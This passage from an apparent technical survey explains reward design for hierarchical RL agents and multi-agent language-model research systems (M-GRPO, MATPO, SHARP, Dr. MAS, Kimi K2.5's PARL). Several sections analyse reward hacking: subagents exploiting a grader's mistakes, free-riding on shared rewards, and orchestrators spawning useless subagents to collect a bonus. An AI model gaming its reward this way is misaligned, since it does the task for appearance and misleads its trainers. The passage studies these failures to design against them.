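The maximum is over the rewards the designer could choose, and h is the agent's whole history while learning with r in an environment drawn from some set. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues say that the designer's reward evaluates the agent's behaviour and the agent's own reward guides it.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

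| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal with this reward loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. This penalty teaches it to drink, although the designer cares only about eating. Every reward that beat the best purely hunger-based one had a penalty of this kind. But some rewards favored not being thirsty so strongly that the animals drank more and ate less.

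Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a separate reward helps because real agents are bounded, meaning their memory, planning or learning is limited. In one of their tests, a bird looks for worms at the ends of three short corridors. When it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

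| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Bird rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Bird that moves at random | 6.0 |
| Bird with the best reward found | 74.5 |
| Agent that keeps track of the places it has checked | 115.3 |

The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and actions the bird had not recently taken in the same situation at 0.989. A bird with this reward searched the corridors systematically, which partly made up for its lack of memory. A bird rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved randomly.

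In another test, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A separate reward helped at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits would do best with the designer's own reward. If they are right, the case for a separate dense reward gets weaker as learners improve.

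The For The Win agents are limited at least by their discount factor, which gives a reward at the end of a match almost no value for most of the match. Their weighted rewards for game events give them something to learn from in the next few seconds.

### Results against people

Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play. Jaderberg and colleagues then held a tournament with 40 people experienced in first-person games, on maps that neither the people nor the agents had seen. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. A person could beat a pair of agents only with an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning.

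Some of this advantage came from speed and aim. The agents hit opponents with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and took 258 milliseconds to respond to a new opponent, compared with 559 for people. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people did. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) also reports that strong human players won 21% of their games against agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. So fast reactions were not the main reason for the agents' success.

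### What the evolved rewards added

These results reflect the performance of the whole system, and the evolved rewards were only one part of it. The agents also had varied opponents, automatically tuned settings, and a neural network with a fast part and a slow part. The slow part helped the agents remember and act consistently, but it set no subgoals and earned no separate reward.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions to separate these effects. They tested them on "fetch", a variant of the game without opponents, which none of the versions below had trained on. These are the average numbers of flags per match, over 10,000 matches:

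| Version | Flags |
|---|---|
| One agent playing against itself, with Quake's points | 9 |
| Population, with Quake's points | 14 |
| Population, with evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, with evolved rewards and the two-speed network | 37 |

The second and third versions differ only in their rewards, so the increase from 14 flags to 23 is the best estimate of what the evolved rewards added. The two-speed network added another 14 flags. The game's scripted bots averaged 14 flags on this test, the same as the population trained with Quake's points.

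This is good evidence that the rewards mattered, but selection may not account for all of the gain. Quake's points are zero for seven of the 13 events, including every event that is bad for the team. The agents with evolved rewards had weights for all 13 from the start, with the right signs. Some of the gain may therefore come from rewarding more events, which a designer could have done by hand. None of the five versions that Jaderberg and colleagues compared used these starting weights without selection. None was a new agent trained on the final weights, which would have tested whether the changes during training mattered.

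The weights did change in a sensible way. The weight for picking up the flag was large early in training and fell later, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag both doubled. At 20% per change, doubling takes about four increases. The agents also defended their own base more late in training, which fits the larger penalty, although better opponents could also have made defence more useful.

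### What selection can correct

Selection corrects a bad dense reward more directly than a top-level agent can. Suppose an agent's reward weight for tagging is so high that it chases opponents and ignores the flags. It will lose, and then copy the reward weights and policy of a better agent. By contrast, the cleaning subagent that broke a vase never received the low score.

But selection only acts on faults that make an agent lose. A harmful habit that doesn't affect the result can survive, and one that helps the team win will spread. The designers rotated the indoor maps at random to stop agents from navigating by the sky. Selection would not have removed this unwanted shortcut, because easier navigation helps an agent win.

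Selection also can't reward an event that isn't on the list of 13. A 20% change never flips a weight's sign, so if the designers got a sign wrong, selection can at best make that weight very small.

A fault can also survive if all the agents share it, because they are compared only with each other. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses by playing repeatedly on a single complicated map. After six hours, the testers could beat the agents consistently. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, the testers won only 25% of the time. The agents had never needed to vary their routes against an opponent who was studying them, so there had been little selection pressure to learn this.

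Small faults take many games to detect. If a bad weight reduces an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 48%, the difference reaches twice the standard error after about 2,500 games. The system can pool results against different opponents, but it still needs many complete matches. With 30 agents playing 450,000 games each, four to a match, the total is about 3.4 million matches. This is practical when a program counts the flags, but needing a person to judge who did better in that many matches would defeat the purpose of the 2016 proposal.

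The correction also comes late, because an agent with newly changed weights plays 1,000 games, or 4.5 million steps, before the weights can change again, and it learns from them at every step. If the weights are bad, this wastes computing time in a simulation, but a robot could do a lot of damage in that many steps.

Selection may also reject a good reward too early. It compares how well agents play now, so a reward that slows an agent's progress at first but would make it better later can lose to one that works quickly. Jaderberg and colleagues list this greediness among the limitations of their method, along with the difficulty of keeping the population diverse. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the same problem with learning rates. People who tune them by hand often keep them high for much of training, but population based training lowers them too soon,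 which hurts final performance. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) instead judges a learned reward by the total task reward over an agent's whole lifetime of training. That gives credit for later benefits, but each judgement takes even longer.

Selection also lacks a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a similar two-level method from 2020, in which the upper level adjusts the weights of a shaping reward to increase the true reward, and notes that this method has no such guarantee either.

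### Learning more than the reward

The closest prominent result from 2025 is DiscoRL (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2025), which learns the whole learning rule instead of just an inner reward. A second neural network learns to produce the targets that an agent's policy and predictions should move towards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the formula for these targets, as in the Q-learning update.

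According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a learned rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari games, measured by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. It outperformed earlier hand-designed rules and also worked on sets of games that weren't used to discover it. The result supports learning parts of the training process that people used to write by hand. It doesn't show how much a learned reward would contribute on its own, and a rule made of a neural network's outputs is harder to inspect than a table of 13 weights.

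*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) instead trains a separate exploratory policy on each of several ready-made synthetic rewards. It then works out how changes to a base policy, passed on through these exploratory policies, would affect the task reward, and updates the base policy to increase that reward. As in Explore & Exploit, the synthetic rewards affect what the system explores, but the final policy's objective is the task reward. A bad synthetic reward could still make the exploration useless, and this method has no selection process to replace bad rewards.

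## M-GRPO: training a language-model researcher and its assistants

The Capture the Flag agents learned everything about their game from reinforcement learning. Language models start this kind of training having already learned from huge amounts of text, so they can follow written instructions, search the web and summarise what they find. In a hierarchy of language models, the top-level agent can write its subgoals in ordinary words, such as "find out when this bridge opened". A subagent can usually make a reasonable attempt at a subgoal it has never trained on, whereas the ant had to learn to walk before it could reach anything.

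The reasons for using a hierarchy are also different. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* that an agent that does its own research soon fills its context with web pages, and that irrelevant material in them can disrupt its planning. If a subagent reads the pages and returns a short report, the top-level agent has much less to read. But like the upper managers in the feudal maze, it then works from a summary and can miss whatever the summary leaves out.

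*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents M-GRPO, a method for training both levels of such a system. The top-level agent, called the main agent, plans how to answer a question, decides what to delegate and writes the final answer. It also has a tool for solving logic problems. The subagent receives a written subtask, works on it for as many steps as it needs, and returns a report. It can search the web and open pages. Both agents start as copies of the same language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they train separately, so each can specialise.

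### A reward with three parts

The main agent earns most of its reward for a correct answer:

R_main = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × correct

"Format" is 1 if the answer has the required structure, and "correct" measures whether it matches the known answer. If the format is invalid, the reward is zero even if the answer is right. Hong and colleagues chose this rule because a badly formatted output could break software that depends on it.

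The subagent's reward has an extra part:

R_sub = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × correct + 0.5 × grade

Here "correct" is the main agent's score, copied to the subagent, and "grade" is a language model's judgement of how well the subagent did its subtask. An invalid format again makes the whole reward zero. Like the subagents in FeUdal Networks and feature control, this subagent learns from a mixture of task reward and synthetic reward.

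The grade supplies the automatic check on subtasks that the 2016 oversight proposal needed. A language model can read a report on a bridge and give an opinion on whether it is thorough and accurate, which would be hard to write a formula for. But the model may be wrong, and a subagent may learn to exploit its mistakes.

This signal carries more information than a bonus for reaching a subgoal, but it is no more frequent. HIRO's ant earned a reward at every step, while M-GRPO's subagent gets one number per subtask, after it has finished searching and reading. Training then applies that number to everything the subagent wrote, including any useless searches. The subagent still gets more feedback than the main agent, which may delegate several subtasks before it earns its one reward for the final answer.

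Hong and colleagues call the balance between the weights 0.4 and 0.5 crucial. Too much weight on the final answer would make the subagent's reward depend heavily on the main agent's mistakes elsewhere, while too much weight on the grade could teach the subagent to write reports that score well but don't help answer the question. This reasoning is sensible, but they report no experiments with other weights.

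### Comparing attempts at the same question

A reward of 0.1 may be good or bad depending on how hard the question is. Many reinforcement learning methods therefore train a second network to predict the reward, then compare the actual reward with the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, does not need the second network. The model attempts each question several times, and GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the average across all of them.

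Each complete attempt that the system records for training is called a rollout. The group-relative advantage of rollout k is

A_k = (R_k − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the main agent makes four attempts at a question:

| Rollout | Answer | Format | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Valid | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.72 |
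| 2 | Wrong | Valid | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.49 |
| 3 | Wrong | Valid | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.49 |
| 4 | Right | Invalid | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.74 |

The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. Training makes the main agent's output in the first rollout more likely and its output in the others less likely. The fourth rollout gets the lowest advantage, even though its answer was right, because it broke the strict format rule.

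To keep a few rollouts from changing the model too much at once, the method maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here ρ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, for example, the objective stops increasing for an output with a positive advantage once that output is 20% more likely than under the old model.

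The advantage is the same for every step of a rollout, so a good plan gets no more credit than a lucky guess at the end. Sparse rewards also remain a problem. If all the attempts at a question earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the main agent learns nothing from the question. Hong and colleagues use eight rollouts per question, so if the system had a 1% chance of answering a question on each attempt, it would have about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once.

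Their training therefore starts with simple questions, on which the agents quickly learn the right format. The second stage uses harder questions, including ones that the untrained system rarely answered correctly.

### Too many reports, or too few

The subagent's advantages need one more step because the number of subagent records varies. The main agent always produces eight rollouts per question, but it may call the subagent once in one rollout and six times in another. The agents also train on separate groups of machines, which work most easily with batches of a fixed size.

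Hong and colleagues keep d subagent records per rollout, choosing d so that about 99% of rollouts make no more than d calls. In their experiments, d is 8. If the main agent makes fewer than eight calls, the system copies randomly chosen records until it has eight, and if it makes more, the system drops some at random. Each question supplies 8 main-agent records and 64 subagent records. The system calculates the subagent's average and standard deviation from those 64, separately from the main agent's.

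Copying also changes how much each call counts. Suppose one rollout has a single call with a reward of 1, and another has eight calls with a reward of 0.1 each. Without copying, the average over the nine calls is 0.2. With eight copies of the single call, the average is 0.55, because both rollouts now have equal weight. This stops a rollout with many calls from dominating the average, but any mistake in grading the single call also counts eight times. The published formula doesn't cover a rollout with no calls, which has nothing to copy.

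The two groups of machines exchange very little. The main agent's machines write its rewards to a shared database, and the subagent's machines read them to calculate R_sub. Each model then updates separately.

In a test on the harder questions, training went better with this scheme than with an earlier one that did not match up the two agents' records. But the earlier scheme also learned from records from older versions of the agents, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of copying and dropping.

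### Trained and frozen subagents

Hong and colleagues compared three systems during the second stage of training. In the first, the main agent and the subagent both kept learning. In the second, the subagent's parameters were frozen after the first stage, and only the main agent kept learning. The third was a single agent that had all the subagent's tools and did its own planning and browsing.

The system with two learning agents earned the highest rewards on the training questions, followed by the one with a frozen subagent and then the single agent. Hong and colleagues also tested the systems every 25 training steps on three public benchmarks. GAIA contains practical questions that require web search and multi-step reasoning, XBench-DeepSearch tests fact-checking and combining information from many sources, and WebWalkerQA tests finding information by following links through websites. They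 report that the system with two learning agents outperformed the other two on all three benchmarks.

This suggests that a frozen subagent limits the system's performance, even when it is a capable language model. Freezing HIRO's subagent also worsened results on the harder ant mazes. The ranking is easier to trust than the size of the differences, because Hong and colleagues publish the results as curves without a table of scores. They ran the benchmarks three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of luck in answering but doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

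The two-agent system trained on 64 processors and the single agent on 32, so some of the gain over the single agent could come from the extra computing power. It is also unclear which part of the subagent's reward mattered, since no version learned only from the final answer or only from the grade. Freezing the subagent also has practical advantages, such as keeping the main agent's old records accurate.

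Two examples illustrate what may have changed in training. One question describes a disassembled Rubik's cube and asks for the colours on a missing piece. Before training, the main agent sent the subagent to search the web twice, never used its logic tool, and got the answer wrong. After training, it had apparently learned when not to delegate. It used the logic tool twice and the subagent only once, to check basic facts about the cube, and got the answer right.

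The other question asks for the zip codes of places where the fish from *Finding Nemo* had been found outside its native range. Before training, the main agent didn't tell the subagent that pet owners had released the fish. After training it did, and the system's answer changed from wrong to right. Hong and colleagues credit the clearer instruction, but that is hard to establish from one example, especially since the new instruction no longer asked for zip codes and the subagent had been trained too.

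### The careful assistant and the lazy one

Suppose the question is which of two bridges opened first. In one rollout, the subagent finds both dates and checks them against a second source, but the main agent misreads the report and gives the wrong answer. In another, the subagent runs no searches and returns a vague paragraph, but the main agent happens to know the answer.

If the subagent's reward depends only on the final answer, it earns 0 for the careful work and 1 for the lazy work. If these are the only two rollouts in the group, their advantages are −1 and +1, so training discourages the careful rollout and encourages the lazy one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls this kind of problem free-riding, in which an agent that contributes almost nothing gets the same credit as the rest of the team.

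Over many rollouts, a shared reward favours careful work if that work makes correct answers more likely. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time with a careful subagent and 60% with a lazy one. If we compare one rollout of each kind, the careful subagent gets the higher reward in 28% of pairs (0.7 × 0.4), the lazy one does in 18% (0.3 × 0.6), and they tie in the remaining 54%. The signal is therefore noisy, though correct on average. If the main agent can answer just as well without help, the shared reward does not favour careful work at all.

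M-GRPO reverses the result for the bridges. If the grader gives the careful report 1 and the vague one 0, the careful subagent earns 0.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the lazy one earns 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. The advantages are now +1 and −1. But a correct final answer adds 0.4, so the careful subagent stays ahead only if its grade is more than 0.8 higher than the lazy one's. If the grader gave the vague report 0.3, the lazy subagent would again earn more.

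### MATPO: the same reward for everyone

Mo and colleagues use a shared reward in MATPO, where a single language model acts as both planner and worker, with different instructions for each role. The workers can search and read web pages. The system compares the reward for the planner's answer with those of other attempts at the same question, and gives the resulting advantage to the planner and all its workers.

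There is a mathematical argument for this. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of all the planner's and workers' actions, along with those of the tools' responses, which training can't change. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the direction in which to change the model to increase the average reward is

∇J = E[ r × ( Σ ∇ log π(planner's actions) + Σ ∇ log π(workers' actions) ) ]

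The same reward r multiplies both sums. Sharing the reward therefore follows from trying to increase the task reward directly. Sharing causes the noise in the bridge example, but it also gives the workers almost no separate objective to pursue at the task's expense. The exception is the 10% of the reward that depends on whether the planner and workers use their tools without errors.

Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-base in this way and compared it with a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO. On GAIA-text, a set of 103 text-only GAIA questions, MATPO scored 42.60% and the single agent 32.16%, a difference of about 11 questions. MATPO also scored higher on WebWalkerQA (33.00% against 30.14%) and on FRAMES (63.64% against 56.22%), which tests answering questions from several sources. On GAIA-text and FRAMES, the single agent got worse after 120 training steps, while MATPO kept improving.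 These results favour having a separate worker, but the experiment didn't compare a shared reward with other ways of rewarding that worker.

MATPO also did better when each worker finished by writing a summary. Without one, the planner sometimes received an unfinished search request or the worker's rambling reasoning instead of an answer. Mo and colleagues found that workers did better, too, when their instructions included the user's original question as well as the subtask. Dayan and Hinton had hidden the higher command from their sub-managers to keep the learning problem small. But a language model can process one more sentence with little extra computation, and the original question may help it identify which details matter.

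Sometimes the planner noticed a problem with a worker's report and could have rejected it, but followed the wrong lead anyway. Mo and colleagues suspect that this happened because the system presented the report as a message from the user, and language models tend to go along with users.

### SHARP: what would have happened without the subagent

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tries to measure each agent's contribution. Its method, SHARP, gives each agent the sum of three rewards:

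α × outcome + β × marginal credit + γ × valid tool use

The outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and every agent receives it. The last term is an average score for whether the agent's tool calls worked. To get the marginal credit of a subagent m, the system masks that subagent's part of the rollout and checks whether the result changes:

credit(m) = outcome(full rollout) − outcome(rollout without m)

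A subagent's credit is 1 if the answer is right only with its help, −1 if the answer is wrong but would have been right without it, and 0 if it made no difference. The planner's credit is a constant times the average credit of its subagents, counting negative credits as zero. If three subagents have credits of 1, 0 and −1, the average is 1/3. The planner can therefore raise its reward by making fewer useless calls.

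This approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team earns among its members. The Shapley value averages a member's contribution over all the teams that could form without them, which is impractical for a large group. SHARP instead removes one subagent at a time from the complete team. This can give a different result when two subagents do the same work. If both find the date that settles the question, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a credit of 0, whereas the Shapley value would give each of them 1/2.

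SHARP doesn't fully solve the bridge problem either. The careful subagent's marginal credit is 0 because the answer was wrong with or without it, and the lazy subagent's is 0 because the main agent already knew the answer. The careful subagent still gets γ if all its searches worked, and the lazy one, which used no tools, gets α. Marginal credit helps more when several subagents work on the same question and only one of them finds something essential.

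*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports the following scores, all with the same underlying model, Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Single agent with GRPO | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 45.93 | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 27.97 | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 30.20 | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 27.89 | 30.81 | 32.56 |

MATPO's scores here are well below those Mo and colleagues published, probably in part because the model is smaller, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful. SHARP's average gain over MATPO is 1.75 points, and more than half of it comes from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. On MuSiQue, giving marginal credit only to the planner raised the score from 47.00 to 47.60, and giving it only to the workers raised the score to 48.00. Giving it to both raised the score to 50.76, a much larger gain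 than the two separate gains combined.

The same method can measure how often delegation helps. After training with SHARP, 12.96% of subagent calls had positive credit, up from 11.03%, and 4.40% had negative credit, down from 5.48%. Removing any one of the remaining calls, about 83% of the total, would not have changed the result. Some of these calls may have been wasted, but others may have found the same information as another subagent.

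### Dr. MAS: a separate average for each agent

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shared reward but changes how the system compares rollouts. In its search system, a verifier decides whether there is enough evidence, then calls an answer agent if there is and a search agent if there isn't.

Suppose four attempts at a question earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the search agent takes part only in the last two. The average for the whole group is 0.75, so ordinary GRPO gives the search agent advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. Its one failure counts three times as much as its one success because the comparison includes attempts in which it did nothing. Dr. MAS compares only the attempts in which the search agent took part, so the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1.

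Feng and colleagues show that using the group's average multiplies the typical squared size of an agent's update by about

( σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)² ) / σ²

where μₖ and σₖ are the agent's own average and standard deviation. For the search agent this is (0.25 + 0.0625) / 0.1875, or about 1.67. When an agent's results differ more from the group's, the factor can become large enough to make training unstable. With separate averages, it is always 1.

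One search system used three separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. Trained with ordinary GRPO, it learned to stop calling its search agent and answered only 28.0% of test questions correctly. Trained with Dr. MAS, it answered 43.8% correctly, slightly more than a single agent's 42.1%. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure under GRPO to unstable updates.

They report an overall improvement of 15.2% on search tasks, but most of it comes from this one case. In the other three search settings, where ordinary GRPO didn't break down, the improvement was about 5%. So separate averages may help mainly by protecting against a collapse in training. M-GRPO also calculates the main agent's and subagent's averages separately, so it has similar protection.

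Separate averages don't stop free-riding, however. In the bridge example, the subagent takes part in both rollouts, so its own average equals the group's, and its careful work still gets −1 while its lazy work gets +1.

M-GRPO and SHARP can favour the careful subagent only if M-GRPO's grade counts for more than the final answer and SHARP's γ is larger than α. Zhang notes that the weights were set by hand in every mixed reward in the survey, and that none of the methods rebalanced them automatically in response to what happened in training. For The Win adjusted its weights by selection, but that took millions of matches. Repeating it with language models that read several web pages per attempt would take a lot of computation.

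## Kimi K2.5: training only the orchestrator

In Agent Swarm, a system built on Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.5, a top-level agent called the orchestrator divides a task among subagents that work in parallel. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), calls the training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). PARL trains only the orchestrator, whereas M-GRPO trains its main agent and its subagent at the same time.

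The orchestrator can search the web and run code itself, and it also has two tools for delegating. One creates a subagent with a name and a written description of its role, and the other gives a subagent a task. Each subagent works separately and returns a single message when it is done. The number of subagents and their roles are not fixed in advance.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video-game footage, stored in 32 files. The orchestrator created one subagent per file to extract frames and write down what happened. It then read their reports and created nine more subagents to make short clips. This shows how the system divides up work, but it is weak evidence of what the orchestrator learned in training, because an instruction file had told it to use parallel subagents for videos that large.

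### Why Moonshot froze the subagents

Moonshot made the subagents from checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training, and kept them fixed while training the orchestrator. In that training, a subagent's report counts as an observation, like a web page that a search tool returns. Training can change how likely the orchestrator is to write a given instruction, but not how a subagent responds to it.

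One of the company's two reasons for training only the orchestrator is that whether the final answer is right doesn't show which subagents did their jobs well. A frozen subagent can't learn to be lazy from a shared reward, as the one in the bridge example did. The orchestrator's reward is still noisy. If it gives a subagent a sensible instruction but misreads the correct report that comes back, training discourages both the instruction and the misreading.

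The other reason for freezing the subagents is that training them together with the orchestrator is unstable. Freezing them avoids most of the non-stationarity that HIRO corrected by relabelling old records. Some remains because Moonshot started with small subagents to save computation and later switched to larger ones, so the same instruction probably produced different results after the switch.

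A drawback of freezing the subagents is that they can't get better at the particular jobs the orchestrator gives them. M-GRPO did better when its subagent kept learning. Moonshot doesn't report a version of Agent Swarm with trained subagents, so we can't tell how much freezing them hurt K2.5's performance, or whether the training would have worked at all without freezing.

### Paying the orchestrator to delegate

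PARL reverses the usual arrangement, in which the extra reward goes to the subagents. The subagents get no reward during this stage, and the orchestrator gets the task reward plus two extra terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures the success and quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish depends on the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents finish. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much r_parallel and r_finish count.

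The first extra term addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything alone. Suppose it answers 40% of questions correctly by itself but only 30% when it delegates, because its instructions are still poor. With practice, it could reach 60% by delegating, but the task reward alone would teach it to delegate less, so it would never get that practice. If creating subagents adds 0.2 to its reward, delegating earns an average of 0.5 and working alone earns 0.4, so the orchestrator keeps practising.

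But an orchestrator can earn this bonus by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and treats it as reward hacking. The r_finish term is meant to prevent it, since subagents are less likely to finish vague or impossible tasks.

Moonshot does not publish the weights or the formulas for the two terms. To see how they might work, suppose that both weights start at 0.3, that r_parallel is 1 if the orchestrator creates any subagents, and that r_finish is the share of subtasks finished:

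| Attempt | Weights at 0.3 | Weights at 0.1 | Weights at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates, all subtasks finished, right answer | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Works alone, right answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Delegates, all subtasks finished, wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Delegates, no subtasks finished, wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Works alone, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with GRPO, the task reward provides no learning signal when every attempt at a question fails, but the extra terms still do. With these terms, however, the orchestrator can get more reward early in training by creating useless subagents than by working alone and failing. It could also raise its finish rate by assigning trivial subtasks, such as looking up today's date, because r_finish measures only whether subagents complete their subtasks, not whether the subtasks were needed.

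For this reason, Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero, so that only the final result counts by the end of training. The extra terms aren't potential-based, so if the weights stayed above zero, the best policy under this reward might differ from the best policy for the task. Reducing the weights to zero removes that conflict from the reward, but the orchestrator may keep habits it learned earlier. In the last column of the table, the orchestrator earns 1 for a right answer whether it used ten subagents or none, so r_perf doesn't discourage it from creating unnecessary ones.

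### Critical steps

The last column also gives the orchestrator no reason to delegate if it can find the answer alone. Moonshot provides one by limiting how long an attempt can take. It measures this in critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent in each group that runs in parallel:

critical steps = Σ ( S_main + max S_sub )

The sum is over the stages of an attempt. S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and max S_sub is the most steps any subagent takes in that stage.

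Suppose a question takes 100 steps of searching and reading. The orchestrator uses one step to assign the work and one to write the answer, or only the second if it works alone:

| Division of the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | 101 | 101 |
| Four subagents take 70, 10, 10 and 10 steps | 102 | 1 + 70 + 1 = 72 |
| Four subagents take 25 steps each | 102 | 1 + 25 + 1 = 27 |
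| The same, plus ten useless subagents that take 20 steps each | 302 | 1 + 25 + 1 = 27 |

With a limit of 50 critical steps, only the balanced divisions finish in time to earn the task reward, so the orchestrator still has an incentive to divide work evenly after the bonus for creating subagents is gone. The last row uses almost three times as much computation as the row above it but has the same number of critical steps. Useless subagents neither help nor hurt the orchestrator in meeting the limit, as long as they finish before the slowest useful one.

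Moonshot also chose training tasks that are hard to complete one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents and downloading many files. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. These tasks give it plenty of practice where delegation helps, but perhaps less where it should work alone.

### What the benchmark scores can tell us

Moonshot reports large improvements from using the swarm. BrowseComp tests whether a system can answer difficult questions by searching the web. WideSearch asks it to collect many pieces of information, and its score, item-level F1, combines how many of the required items the system finds with how many of its items are correct. The third test is Moonshot's own. All the scores are the developer's figures:

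| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 alone, with context management | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, the swarm scores 17.8 points more than K2.5 alone. However, a single agent can gain 14.3 of those points with simple context management, which discards earlier history when it gets too long. Without this, any attempt that overfills the context counts as a failure. So much of the swarm's advantage may come from keeping long web pages out of the orchestrator's context. Moonshot ran this benchmark only once, so some of the remaining 3.5 points could be luck.

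The WideSearch scores are averages of four runs, which makes the 6.3-point gain more reliable. The swarm gains 16.7 points on Moonshot's own test, but Moonshot designed the tasks to reward parallel work, so we should expect the swarm to do well there.

The swarm can also use far more computation than a single agent. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator may take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so ten subagents could make 1,000 tool calls. Moonshot doesn't compare the swarm with a single agent that uses the same total number of steps. It reports that the swarm reaches a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with a larger advantage at higher scores, but a shorter running time doesn't mean that the swarm uses less computation in total.

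We can't tell from these scores how much PARL contributed, because Moonshot doesn't report results for an orchestrator with the same tools and subagents but without this training. The best evidence is a graph of PARL training, on which accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rise steadily. Since the subagents weren't learning, most of the increase in accuracy probably comes from the orchestrator, though the switch to larger subagents may have helped. The graph covers training tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on BrowseComp or WideSearch came from training. Moonshot also doesn't test the reward terms separately, so although its account of serial collapse and spurious parallelism is plausible, we don't know how often either would have happened without the extra terms.

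Moonshot has since made the swarm larger. According to Zhang, it reported a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and 300 and 4,000 for its successor, K2.6. K2.6 also came with a preview of "Claw Groups", which coordinates agents from different companies. Zhang treats the figures as company claims that nobody has independently reproduced. A higher limit is also not evidence that the additional subagents improve the answers.

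### E3-Orch: a reward for each decision

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the subagents and gives the orchestrator extra reward, but it rewards the orchestrator's individual decisions. In each round, the orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, or milestone, plans the subtasks needed to reach it, and assigns each one to a subagent. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel. The orchestrator then uses the results to choose the next milestone or give a final answer.

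The outcome of a whole attempt is weak evidence about any one of these decisions, so the system returns to the moment before a decision, makes a different choice and runs the rest of the task again. The attempts form a tree whose branches share the same history until they split, which makes it easier to tell whether a particular milestone or plan was good.

Each decision gets three rewards:

- The performance reward depends on how many of the attempts that follow from the decision succeed.
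- The cost reward is higher if the decision leads to less computation than the alternatives tried at the same point.
- The completeness reward is 1 if the milestone or plan has the right format and the system can carry it out, and 0 otherwise.

The performance reward takes account of the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If k out of n attempts succeed, it is

R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

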